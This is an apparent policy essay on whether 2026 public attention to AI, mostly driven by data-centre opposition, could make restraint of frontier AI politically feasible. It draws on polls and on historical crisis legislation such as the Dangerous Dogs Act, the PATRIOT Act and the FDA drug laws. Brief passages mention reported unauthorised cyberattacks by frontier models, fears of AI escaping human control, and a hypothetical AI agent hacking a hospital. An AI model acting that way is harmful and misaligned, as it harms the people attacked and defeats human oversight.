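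Echelon asks people to rank issues, so each respondent has one first choice and the first-choice shares add up to 100. Exit poll respondents rate each issue instead, and can call any number of them major. Nearly nine in ten voters also called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026). Both polls could therefore be right about the same 100 voters. One voter might put AI first, while another 55 put something else first, usually prices, but blame a nearby data centre for their electricity bills and count it as a major factor.

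The items also differ. Echelon's respondents saw the words "Artificial intelligence", whereas the exit poll item covered data centres. Accounts of its wording vary. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) has "AI and data centers", Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) has "AI data centers". Someone who objects to a noisy data centre nearby could say yes to any of these without having a view on AI models. CBS and NBC both reported that more than half of voters considered the matter a major factor, but this is probably the same finding, since a single firm, SSRS, ran exit polls for a consortium of media organisations.

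An issue that 23 percent of voters call crucial, as in the exit poll, could still decide a close race even if hardly anyone ranks it first, provided that the candidates differ on it. Voters saw little difference between the parties in July, when Daniller and colleagues found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, compared with 33 percent on the budget deficit. By November several Democrats, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, had made data centres a central part of their campaigns. Politicians with their own polling evidently thought the issue would win votes, which is some evidence that it mattered more than congressional staff had assumed in April.

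### Was there a spike?

Showing a spike in attention requires asking the same question, in the same words, before and after the supposed rise. Open-ended questions can detect a spike. In June 2018, four months after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, 8 percent of registered voters in a Pew telephone survey named guns as the issue they most wanted candidates to talk about, up from fewer than 1 percent in August 2006.

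The best repeated measurement for AI covers only about five months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Most respondents took part in both rounds, which makes small changes easier to detect.

| Annenberg question | Feb–Mar | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% |
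| Thinks government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| Expects AI's effect on the United States to be negative | 42% | 39% |
| Opposes new data centres in the local area | 49% | 61% |

Only the last row, opposition to data centres, shows a clear change. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 7 to 17 points, and opposition grew by 12.5 points among the 1,241 people who answered both times. The changes in the two rows above it could be due to chance. Self-reported exposure to AI was flat. Exposure is an imperfect proxy for salience, since people can hear a lot about a subject without caring about it, but it should have risen somewhat if AI had been taking over public conversation during those months.

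The second wave ended on 19 July, before most of what people call the surge of 2026. AP dates the industry-wide argument about the speed of AI development to the autumn. A fair test would therefore compare an autumn poll with one from before July. The most promising autumn poll is The Economist/YouGov (2026), which on 2–5 October asked 1,381 registered voters an open question about the most important issue. If AI's share of the answers was several times its share in the spring, that would be good evidence of a spike.

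None of the other polls can replace that comparison. Echelon's ranking dates from June and the Pew question from July, while AP gives the 64 percent for "too fast" without an earlier figure. The four results on local data centres can't be read as a trend, because only the first two come from the same question. Opposition on that question was 49 percent in the winter and 61 percent in early summer, while an August survey found 65 percent and the exit poll 76 percent. Annenberg's respondents could also answer "neither", as a quarter did in the summer, and that alone would make opposition look lower than in a poll without a middle option.

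Polls from the weeks around the election limit how far AI can have risen. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) ranked the economy first in early October. At the end of the month, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. In *AP Voter Poll* (PBS News, 2026), about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 voters for all other issues combined. Within that remainder, AI could have risen from 1 percent to 5 or even 10 percent, a large spike by the standard of guns in 2018, but it had not become a leading issue.

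AI probably mattered more to voters in November than in the spring, mostly because of data centres, so a weak form of the first premise is plausible. The stronger claim, that AI rivalled the issues that usually decide American elections, looks false.

### News coverage, searches and regulation

Attention to AI also jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that earlier jump is easier to document. One analysis combined articles from GDELT, a database that tracks news worldwide, with Google search data and a hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. It covered AI and, for comparison, nuclear energy. Regulatory events on AI rose from 0.15 per month before ChatGPT's release to 1.00 per month after it. The period after the release also had the largest jump in searches and the most favourable sustained coverage of AI in the data.

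Governments became more active while journalists were at their most enthusiastic, which is surprising because people usually assume that alarming news leads to regulation. A technology may only need to become prominent for governments to act, whether people are frightened of it or excited by it. The order of events was also unexpected, because public searches predicted more favourable coverage (p = 0.006, so a link this strong would rarely turn up by chance) but favourable coverage did not predict searches (p = 0.905). Once the analysis took searches into account, the volume of news coverage did not help predict regulation.

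These results only weakly support the idea that attention causes regulation. The statistical tests could not establish whether attention comes first or whether new capabilities, news, searches and laws rose together. Attention to AI made essentially one big jump, so the sample is close to a single case. Some of the regulatory activity that followed was already under way, since the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The count also includes regulatory events of any kind, so it doesn't distinguish restraint from much milder measures.

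### What people are attending to

The public's main concerns about AI call for different laws, so a legislator who wants to respond has to choose which concern to address. Most of those laws would not restrict frontier AI.

| Concern | Reading in 2026 | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres nearby | 61% oppose new ones in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July) | Local bans and moratoria |
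| Electricity bills | 54% very concerned about the price of electricity (Daniller and colleagues, July) | Rules on who pays for power and grid connections |
| Jobs | 58% expect AI to harm employment (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July) | Retraining, benefits, taxes |
| Children | 61% expect harm to children's safety online (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July) | Age limits and product rules |
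| Pace and control | 64% think AI is developing "too fast" (AP-NORC, September) | Blocking powers, a pause or a ban |

Concern about electricity costs gives the least support to limits on frontier AI, because a law making data centres pay for their own power would address the complaint without stopping laboratories from training models. Crowell & Moring lists several bills of this sort, including one that would require data centres to disclose their emissions and their energy and water use, and another that would protect ratepayers from the costs of connecting data centres. The firm puts these in a separate category from bills on frontier model safety.

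The worry about children is similar in this respect. In Echelon's June poll, 68 percent supported a law to keep anyone under 16 from using AI. Such a law would still let companies build any model and release it to adults.

Jobs are a harder case, because stopping AI development would in principle protect them. But governments have cheaper and more familiar responses to unemployment. People also seem more concerned about jobs in the country as a whole than about their own. Most of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to harm employment, but in the winter wave only 29 percent were worried about losing their own job or hours to it.

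Opposition to data centres supports one kind of restraint, a moratorium on building them. Frontier models need a great deal of computing power, so a national cap on new data centres would probably slow the development of these models. Local bans would slow it much less, because projects might move to other states, as The Free Press Journal notes. Under either policy, existing data centres could still be used to train models.

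It is unclear how much of this opposition is about AI. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes the August survey, in which researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs, while 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. In Echelon's poll, 53 percent opposed a data centre for searches and video streaming and 62 percent opposed one for AI, so most people who objected to the AI data centre would apparently have objected to the ordinary one too.

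Some evidence points the other way. CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose local data centres, while those who think it will help society are more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for a wider fear. But he listed fears about jobs, energy prices and the power of large technology companies. He did not mention losing control of AI systems, although someone in his position would have good reason to.

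Loss of control is the concern that most directly supports restraint, but the polls are least informative about it. AP describes a public that overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, which shows broad agreement but not how many people would give up anything for it. The answer "too fast" is also ambiguous, because people may give it out of concern about jobs or schools. The thirteen areas Annenberg asked about, from medical research to the creative arts, included neither loss of control nor the use of AI to make weapons.

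### Does attention track the gravest risks?

Leicht expects this mismatch to persist. AI affects people through complicated systems, so they rarely see what it has done and rely on simple stories instead. Once the idea of losing jobs to AI is familiar, he thinks voters will blame AI for unemployment whatever its cause. But the risks he considers among the most pressing have few visible warning signs. These include attacks with cyber or biological weapons, the erosion of social institutions, and models that act unpredictably. He adds that many prominent critics of AI are sceptics, who find it easier to believe that the industry is an environmentally destructive scam than that it is building something powerful and dangerous.

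In his account, politicians then widen the gap by attaching AI to causes they already have. Sanders treats it as another case of corporate power, and Senator Josh Hawley treats it as another case of big technology companies behaving badly. How prominent the issue becomes depends on whether voters accept the link between AI and an older grievance and how strongly they feel about that grievance, neither of which has much to do with how dangerous the models are.

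The polling from 2026 fits Leicht's account fairly well. The only attitude that clearly changed between Annenberg's two waves was about local data centres, which people associate with bills and water. Energy costs were becoming a bigger worry at about the same time. The share of adults who were very concerned about gas prices rose from 34 to 56 percent between January and July. Lori Lodes, the president of the campaign group Climate Power, told reporters that data centres were an issue that "really defined affordability for folks". The timing of the two trends doesn't show that one caused the other.

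He advises keeping frontier safety out of the public argument for as long as possible and settling it through compromise between industry and advocates of regulation. He thinks rules written under public pressure are likely to be slightly wrong, and that a slightly wrong rule on frontier models could do more harm than good.

One problem with this argument is that at least one of his grave risks has become visible. AP's account of why Congress is under pressure begins with unauthorised cyberattacks by frontier models and the fear that AI could escape human control. If such incidents continue, public attention could shift towards the risks that worry specialists without anyone having to explain them in the abstract.

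Misdirected attention may also be useful. Crowell & Moring expect the new Congress to press for legislation on both data centres and frontier model safety, so one of Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs could use public anger about electricity to advance a frontier safety bill. Leicht partly agrees, since he recommends preparing good proposals for issues that will become salient regardless. He worries that politicians will choose the version that fits their slogans. That worry supports having better drafts ready, but it doesn't obviously justify keeping the subject quiet.

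The case for quiet compromise also depends on companies being willing to compromise. Leicht grants that if industry seems likely to oppose every rule, it is rational for advocates to draw public attention to AI. But he argues that AI policy differs from the long fight against tobacco companies because advocates of regulation are now well funded and policymakers in Washington listen to them. Someone who thinks companies will give way only under electoral pressure can accept his whole account of how public attention goes wrong and still prefer it to no attention.

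Leicht's plan also faces a democratic objection, which he says keeps him up at night. The plan would delay the public's say on a technology that may affect everyone. He answers that elected officials should have a chance to work out a policy first, and that voters can then judge them on their record. Representative government handles most technical subjects this way, but the answer is weaker if the fear is of irreversible damage, because voters can't undo that damage afterward.

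## What policymakers do when attention jumps

Officeholders under pressure sometimes adopt options they had refused, as the second premise of the pivotal-moment argument requires. But what they adopt depends on which proposals are already drafted, who might be blamed, and whether something easier than passing a law would satisfy the public.

### From alarm to bill

The legislative timetable usually changes first, as party leaders set other business aside. Committees with some claim to the subject then compete for it, because a hearing on something in the news brings the chair publicity. Agencies compete too, since whichever takes charge may get staff and money. This competition gives critics more places to be heard, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect, but it can also produce several rival bills, none with a majority.

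Inaction also becomes riskier for politicians. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, which in ordinary times is a reason to leave things alone. After a shock, the same motive can push them to act, since voters may blame them if there is another victim. In June 1991 John MacGregor, who managed the British government's business in the House of Commons, argued for rushing through a ban on fighting dogs, saying the public "would not forgive us" for failing to act (Hansard, 1991).

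Officials who have to act within weeks can't design much from scratch, so they look for existing drafts, which Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs supply. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay for people who want to influence AI policy after a crisis, gabsherm claims that the content of crisis legislation comes almost entirely from existing proposals. For example, a commission on cybersecurity published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020. Congress drew heavily on them for a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents.

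The essay's examples are all laws that passed, so they can't show how often a ready proposal fails. The 2022 law imposes a reporting duty, the lightest form of regulation, and it took more than a year. As gabsherm points out, all the laws in the essay grew out of relationships inside government. Advocates who want to restrain AI from outside government would need to build such relationships before a crisis.

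Opponents adapt as well. Defending the status quo looks bad in the week after an accident, so they have reason to shape the response instead. They can delay it by asking for a study or narrow it by changing who must comply. They can also preempt it with a weak national law that overrides stricter state laws, or substitute a different measure that answers the same complaint. A company can do any of these while truthfully saying that it supports regulation.

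### Why cheap responses can displace costly ones

An officeholder who wants to respond has several options, which differ greatly in cost. In rough order, for the United States:

| Response | What it takes | How it can lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A few hours | People forget it |
| Hearing | A willing committee chair | The committee moves to another subject |
| Inquiry | Staff and several months | The government ignores the findings |
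| Voluntary accord | Companies willing to sign | A company stops complying |
| Executive order | A president acting within existing powers | A later president revokes it |
| Statute | A win at every veto point | A later legislature repeals it |
| New agency | A statute, then money every year | A later legislature cuts its budget |

An easy response can remove enough blame that a harder one is no longer worth the effort. In a hypothetical example, a legislator wants to minimize the sum of blame and effort, and doing nothing after an accident would bring her 10 units of blame. A hearing removes 40 percent of the blame and takes 1 unit of effort, for a total of 7. A voluntary accord removes 70 percent and takes 2 units of effort, for a total of 5. A statute removes 90 percent and takes 5, for a total of 6. She chooses the accord, but would have chosen the statute if there were no accord, so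 companies that dislike the statute have good reason to offer one.

The size of the shock matters too. If doing nothing brings 20 units of blame and the other numbers stay the same, the accord comes to 8 and the statute to 7, so she prefers the statute. She also prefers it after the smaller accident if the accord is so plainly empty that it removes only 40 percent of the blame. The example leaves out time, which usually favours the easier response. An inquiry can report after the public has lost interest, and a legislator who would rather not vote can reasonably say she is waiting for its findings.

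But responses that demand little of policymakers can also lead to more demanding ones, as Carter's inquiry into Three Mile Island did. The cybersecurity commission produced proposals that Congress later used. An inquiry or accord is more likely to lead to further action if it has a deadline and someone with legal powers has to respond to the result. Both conditions are worth checking when companies sign a voluntary accord, as AI companies did at the White House in September 2026.

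### The contest over what a crisis means

In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009) examined fifteen cases in which officeholders and their critics fought over how serious an event was, what had caused it and who was responsible. They call these fights framing contests, and define crisis exploitation as the deliberate use of such a contest to change how much support an officeholder or a policy has.

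People can present the same event as bad luck that needs no special response, as a threat to arrangements worth defending, or as proof that those arrangements have failed. They then argue over blame and policy. Critics can concentrate blame on the people in office or spread it around, and officeholders can accept responsibility or deny it. On policy, reformers can demand a new approach or settle for adjustments, while defenders of existing policy can resist all change or try to contain it.

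A minister may resign while the policy survives, or a government may protect itself by abandoning its own policy. Boin and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends partly on whether the cause of the crisis seems to lie outside the government, how long the government's leaders have held office, and whether experts or politicians run the official inquiry.

If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the developer might call it a mistake in setting up a test. A security agency might call it an attack and ask for money to build AI systems that defend networks. Advocates of restraint might call it proof that nobody can reliably control such agents. All three could accept the same technical report. Public attention would make this disagreement more important but wouldn't settle it. Officials would probably prefer the security agency's account, because it gives them something to do without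 implying that they should have regulated earlier.

### The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991

On 8 May 1991 two pit bull terriers attacked Frank Tempest and severely injured his face. Ten days later another pit bull seriously injured Rucksana Khan, a six-year-old girl in Bradford. On 21 May the British prime minister, John Major, said that a ban on importing dogs bred for fighting would begin at midnight, according to the John Major Archive. The next day the home secretary, Kenneth Baker, promised a ban on owning them. He introduced a bill on 4 June, and the government gave the Commons a single sitting on 10 June to complete every stage, finishing by 4 am. The bill became law on 25 July, less than ten weeks after the attack in Bradford.

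This case supports the second premise about as directly as any could. Roy Hattersley, who led for the Labour opposition, said that his party had proposed in March 1990 everything Baker was now announcing, and that the government had voted it down. Bob Cryer, a Bradford MP, said that ministers would not have acted without the attack on Rucksana Khan, even though there had been many similar attacks before it (both exchanges are in Hansard). Ministers adopted a ban, not just a duty to report. *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies* (2002), which compares dog laws in several Western European countries, finds that even one dog bite can, in the right political conditions, confront policymakers with a "forced choice" and temporarily remove the usual obstacles.

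But the government had been working on part of the Act before the attacks. It had consulted on dog control in June 1990, and it already planned to bring forward proposals on dogs of other breeds that summer. One result was a new offence of letting any dog get dangerously out of control in public. The attacks greatly sped up the timetable and led the government to add the ban on fighting dogs, which had been prepared much less.

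It was also the harder part to draft. Officials had warned Baker that the pit bull, a cross-breed, would be difficult to define. The bill covered "any dog of the type known as the pit bull terrier" and required an accused owner to prove that his dog was not one (Hansard, 10 June).

The ban addressed the most visible attacks, which were a minority of the serious ones. An MP told Baker that pit bulls were responsible for 111 of the 465 serious dog attacks in London over the preceding year, or about 24 percent. Another said, according to Hansard, that police forces did not routinely record the breed, so the share is uncertain. Baker answered that pit bulls attacked without warning and that adults could not stop them once they had started. That is a fair argument for treating pit bulls differently, since a count of attacks doesn't show how bad each one was, but banning them does little for people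 attacked by other breeds.

Labour and several animal welfare groups also wanted a national register of all dogs. In 1988 Parliament had given ministers the power to create one, but they had never used it. The government refused again in 1991, saying that the owners in the recent attacks were already known and that Ireland had registered only about a third of its dogs. David Winnick, a Labour MP, suspected that ministers had imposed the tight timetable because support for registration was growing on their own side. MacGregor replied that the timetable was needed to protect the public by the summer. Whatever the motive, the measure that passed was narrow and severe. Registration was broader and milder and had been debated for many more years, but having a proposal ready was not enough when the people in charge of the timetable disliked it.

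In November 1993, after a dog had killed another child, the parliamentary motion *Control Of Dangerous Dogs (No.2)* (Allen, 1993) called the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 "totally inadequate" and asked for national registration again. Parliament amended the Act in 1997 and 2014. *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025) quotes a 2008 judgment that called the Act "a notoriously ill-conceived statute".

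Enforcement also seems to have depended on public attention. Prosecutions for possessing a banned dog fell from 209 in 1992 to 1 in 2003, according to figures from the RSPCA, an animal charity. They rose to 354 in 2010, after a dog killed a five-year-old girl, Ellie Lawrenson, and the government reviewed how police enforced the law. Police forces had also begun to train specialist officers, so the increase doesn't show that banned dogs had become more common.

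### The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001

On 11 September 2001 the terrorist group al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. President George W. Bush's administration sent Congress a draft law about a week later, and he signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks. The House passed the final bill by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. The Act gave investigators wider powers to intercept communications, obtain records and share intelligence.

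Law enforcement agencies had wanted some of the PATRIOT Act's powers for years before it passed. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, President Bill Clinton asked for broader wiretapping powers, including easier use of "roving" taps, which follow a suspect from one telephone to another. Congress left them out of the anti-terrorism law it passed in 1996 because civil libertarians in both parties objected. Congress relaxed the rule on roving taps for criminal cases in 1998, and the PATRIOT Act extended the taps to foreign intelligence investigations. The Act also let investigators search a home and tell the owner later. Congress had dropped similar wording from a 1999 bill about methamphetamine.

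Opponents narrowed the Act but could not stop it. The administration had asked for power to detain foreign suspects indefinitely without charge, but Congress generally required the government to charge them or begin deportation within seven days. Sceptics also won expiry dates for many of the surveillance powers. Even so, the urgency let party leaders replace a more cautious bill, which the House Judiciary Committee had approved unanimously, with a text closer to what the administration wanted.

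Some of what passed had little to do with the attacks. Investigators can delay notice of a search for ordinary federal crimes, and they have done so far more often in drug cases than in terrorism cases. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a more serious example. Iraq had not carried out the attacks, but some officials and their allies had argued for removing its government since the late 1990s. After September 2001, their general view that hostile states were an intolerable danger seemed much more convincing, and they prevailed over colleagues who had been at least as influential before. There was little public demand for an invasion until the administration began to argue for one.

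A shock can strengthen any group whose worldview it seems to confirm, even if that group's proposal would not have prevented it. If a criminal used AI to help make a weapon, people who mainly fear losing control of AI might win a pause on training larger models, or officials who mainly fear China might win money to build such models faster.

The PATRIOT Act's quick passage is weaker evidence than it seems that public attention can make AI restraint politically feasible. Powerful agencies wanted the new authority for themselves, and no large industry stood to lose its main product. A law to stop the release of an AI model would have less support inside government and much better-funded opposition.

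### How an issue becomes partisan

A proposal that needs votes from both parties can also fail because attention gives the parties more reasons to disagree. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff looked for the points at which this happens in American state AI legislation between 2019 and 2022. They emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. They also studied the debates and votes in four cases of enacted regulation, one of which covers both an Illinois law and a later amendment to it.

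At that time, 65 percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. They disagreed about how to do it. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans chose formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight or self-regulation by industry.

| Measure | Main requirement | Support |
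|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Open risk scores for defendants awaiting trial to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Get applicants' consent before AI reviews their video interviews | Both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Report applicants' race to the state in some AI-based hiring | A small block of Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021 | Make insurers test their AI systems for discrimination and report the results | Party-line vote |
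| Colorado, 2022 | Pause new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Some Republican support |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four partisan triggers: how people define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part, and which existing policy area they attach the issue to. In Idaho, the bill's sponsor at first wanted to require proof that the risk scores were free of racial bias. Some legislators denied the bias existed, so he dropped the requirement and argued only for transparency. The bail industry, which feared losing business to risk scores, also helped him. In Colorado, the insurance bill set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and legislators took their usual sides.

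Sponsors can sometimes avoid a trigger by choosing where to place an issue, which the study calls subsystem shopping. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, so the debate was not only about crime. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it. It passed with some Republican votes even though it was stricter than the previous year's insurance law, so strict measures don't always divide the parties. But the bill only paused purchases by public bodies, and companies could still build the technology and sell it to everyone else.

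Early agreement on mild rules can also be misleading. Democrats may accept a notification duty as a first step towards stronger rules, and Republicans because it makes stronger rules seem unnecessary. Jacobson and colleagues call this a "pseudo-consensus". An Illinois Democrat worried that notification alone would let employers justify using AI in hiring without dealing with racial discrimination. A mild law can displace stronger action, just as responses short of legislation can.

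The study has weaker evidence that the bipartisan window is closing than it has about what divides the parties. Support narrowed in Illinois between 2019 and 2021, but it widened in Colorado between 2021 and 2022, when the subject changed. For the period after 2022, the study relies mainly on national opinion research and federal politics. It also covers only bills that passed, so it cannot show how often a partisan trigger killed one. Because its cases predate ChatGPT, they don't show what happens to a bill during a surge of attention to AI.

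Still, a surge would probably speed up the changes they think close the window. Vague worries about AI turn into specific complaints associated with one party, and developers who used to lobby haphazardly become organised. Attention could then get a bill floor time but also lose it the other party's votes. In the United States Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, losing those votes would usually kill it. The PATRIOT Act got 98 votes, but it responded to a foreign enemy, whereas restraint on AI would fall largely on American companies.

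## National rules that failed before a disaster and passed after it

Governments have sometimes failed for years to impose costly rules on their own industries, then imposed them soon after a disaster. Five well-known examples are the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, the American Oil Pollution Act of 1990, Australia's gun agreement of 1996 and Germany's decision in 2011 to close its nuclear plants. In each case, some people had wanted a similar rule before the disaster, but opponents who stood to lose from it had blocked it.

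A law that follows a disaster might have passed anyway, or for reasons other than public protest. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) write that scholars of regulation commonly believe disasters cause such laws. In the usual story, a dramatic event shows what an unregulated market can do, the public protests, and elected officials respond. They observe that so many people accept this story that hardly anyone has examined it. All five examples ended in a new rule, so they can't show how often disasters lead to one, but they do give some idea of what a disaster adds to a campaign already under way.

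### The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938

Under the American food and drug law of 1906, a company could sell a lethal medicine as long as the product met its own stated standard and carried no false label. In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland, a physician from New York, introduced a bill to replace that law. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then part of the Department of Agriculture, had supplied most of the bill's contents. The bill would have covered cosmetics and advertising, required many medicines to disclose their formulas, and let the Secretary of Agriculture set quality grades for food.

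The bill did not require official approval before a drug went on sale. Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the bill, tells its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. He thought a licensing system would protect consumers much better, but the bill's reception convinced him that Congress would never have accepted one. He also doubted that anyone yet had the scientific knowledge to run a comprehensive system.

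Nearly every member of the House had an affected business in his district. Makers of packaged medicines led the opposition. Publishers feared losing advertising, and apple growers objected to limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on their fruit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lobbied to keep its authority over advertising. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to restrict the FDA's power to seize a mislabelled product in several places at once. In June 1936 the House rejected a compromise on advertising by 190 to 70, which killed the bill for that Congress.

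In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association. More than 100 people died in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. (Cavers, writing within about a year, put the toll at 73 or more.)

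The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. It could legally seize the drug only because the label was false. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it.

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, 257 days after the reports from Tulsa. Its section on new drugs had not been in any of the earlier bills. A manufacturer had to send the Secretary of Agriculture its safety tests, along with the drug's composition, production methods and proposed label. It could start selling after 60 days unless the Secretary refused, and he could extend the wait to 180 days. This gave him the power to block a release, the third of the five rungs. The section was slightly weaker than Copeland's first draft,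 which would have required a positive finding that a drug was not unsafe.

The deaths did much less to strengthen the rest of the bill. In March 1938, five months later, Congress left advertising with the FTC and gave the agency only modest new penalties. Copeland had already dropped the food grades in 1934 to placate publishers, and nobody restored them. On 1 June the House passed a version that let any of more than 80 district courts suspend a regulation nationwide, as the apple growers wanted. Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace said he would rather keep the old law than accept this clause, and House and Senate negotiators softened it.

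Some new law would probably have passed without the elixir, and Cavers says there was seldom reason to doubt it. Companies depended on consumers' goodwill and feared being seen to defeat every reform, so they tried to get a weak law instead. The Food and Drug Law Institute, in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, is less confident that the bill could have passed without public support. Cavers worked on the bill and admits to being a biased judge, and he might well prefer to credit persistence over an accident. But he also says that the deaths were directly responsible for the new-drug section. Without them, Congress would most likely have passed a law with better labels and stronger enforcement but no review of drugs before sale.

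It is less clear that public attention made the difference. Newspapers and radio stations warned people about the elixir, but they largely ignored the bill. According to Cavers, The New York Times seems to have put the bill on its front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the law passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it.

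The FDA's part is easier to document. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP) notes that the agency had surveyed sulfanilamide manufacturers that summer, and that an outline for regulating the drug existed before the poisonings. During the search, FDA head Walter Campbell complained publicly that he had to rely on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding". The Senate then asked Wallace for a report. *Drugs that will take little lives*, an article by the British medical defence organisation MDDUS, says that his report presented the deaths as avoidable and that Congress used it to redraft the stalled bill. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later history of the FDA, describes a long record of officials using such opportunities to expand their influence. On this evidence, the deaths helped mainly by giving a respected agency a specific and obviously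 relevant request to make of legislators already working on a bill.

### Thalidomide and the drug amendments of 1962

The next major drug law began as a campaign against high prices. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes an earlier report that made similar complaints. It found that three manufacturers made 47.4 percent of all antibiotics by 1956, and that marketing accounted for between a third and a half of the price. Kefauver's bill of April 1961 would have made companies license their patented drugs to competitors after three years, in return for a royalty. It would also have required proof that a drug worked, since the 1938 Act required only that it be safe.

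Drug companies fought the patent provisions hardest, and they had allies among conservative senators. In June 1962, officials from President John F. Kennedy's administration and industry representatives produced a substitute bill with no patent provisions. Kefauver denounced it publicly, the administration withdrew its support, and the bill appeared dead.

Meanwhile an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had been holding up an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She used powers Congress had added after the elixir deaths. Each time the 60-day review period was about to end, she told the company, Richardson-Merrell, that its evidence was incomplete. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

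This news from Germany did almost nothing for Kefauver. But on 15 July 1962 The Washington Post published an article on Kelsey's refusal, and Americans then learned that the drug had been in their own country too. The 1938 Act let companies give unapproved drugs to qualified experts for research, and Richardson-Merrell had used this exemption to supply more than a thousand doctors. About 20,000 American patients took thalidomide in what the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls an unregulated clinical trial. Investigators linked the drug to deformities in 17 children born in the United States.

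Kennedy signed the amendments on 10 October 1962. That was 87 days after the newspaper article but more than ten months after the German withdrawal, so an estimate of how fast a disaster produces law depends on the starting date. For most American voters and legislators, the starting point was probably the article.

Under the amendments, companies had to show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug worked. They also had to wait for the FDA to approve it, whereas before they could sell it if the agency missed a deadline. Researchers generally had to get patients' consent before testing drugs on them. The FDA took over the regulation of prescription drug advertising, a power reformers had failed to win for it in 1938. The final law left out the patent measures. It considerably strengthened an existing power to block releases, so it stayed on the third rung.

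The main new requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with the disaster. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so the requirement would not have kept it off the market, and Kelsey had already done that under existing law. The rules on consent and research did address what had gone wrong in the United States. But the effectiveness rule came from Kefauver's older campaign, and it passed because his bill was available and the FDA had suddenly become popular, which is very close to what Kingdon would have predicted.

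A milder law might have passed in the next few years without thalidomide. Kennedy had asked Congress in March 1962 to require proof that drugs worked, and the industry had shown that it would negotiate if the patent provisions were dropped. Those provisions failed even with the public strongly on Kefauver's side, so drug companies gave way on testing but kept the patent protection that earned them the most money.

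### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990

From the mid-1970s, members of Congress proposed a single federal law on who pays for oil spills. They could not agree whether it should override state laws, some of which made shipowners liable without limit. Oil and shipping companies wanted one limit for the whole country, and many members of the House wanted the United States to join two international agreements, revised in 1984, that would have set one. In the Senate, George Mitchell of Maine refused to accept a law that stopped states from demanding more. Congress created a fund for spills in 1986 but did not then pass the law needed to use the money.

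Attempts to change tanker design had failed too. In 1977 President Carter proposed that large tankers have double bottoms, so that a ship might keep its cargo if it struck a rock. An international conference the next year adopted cheaper changes instead.

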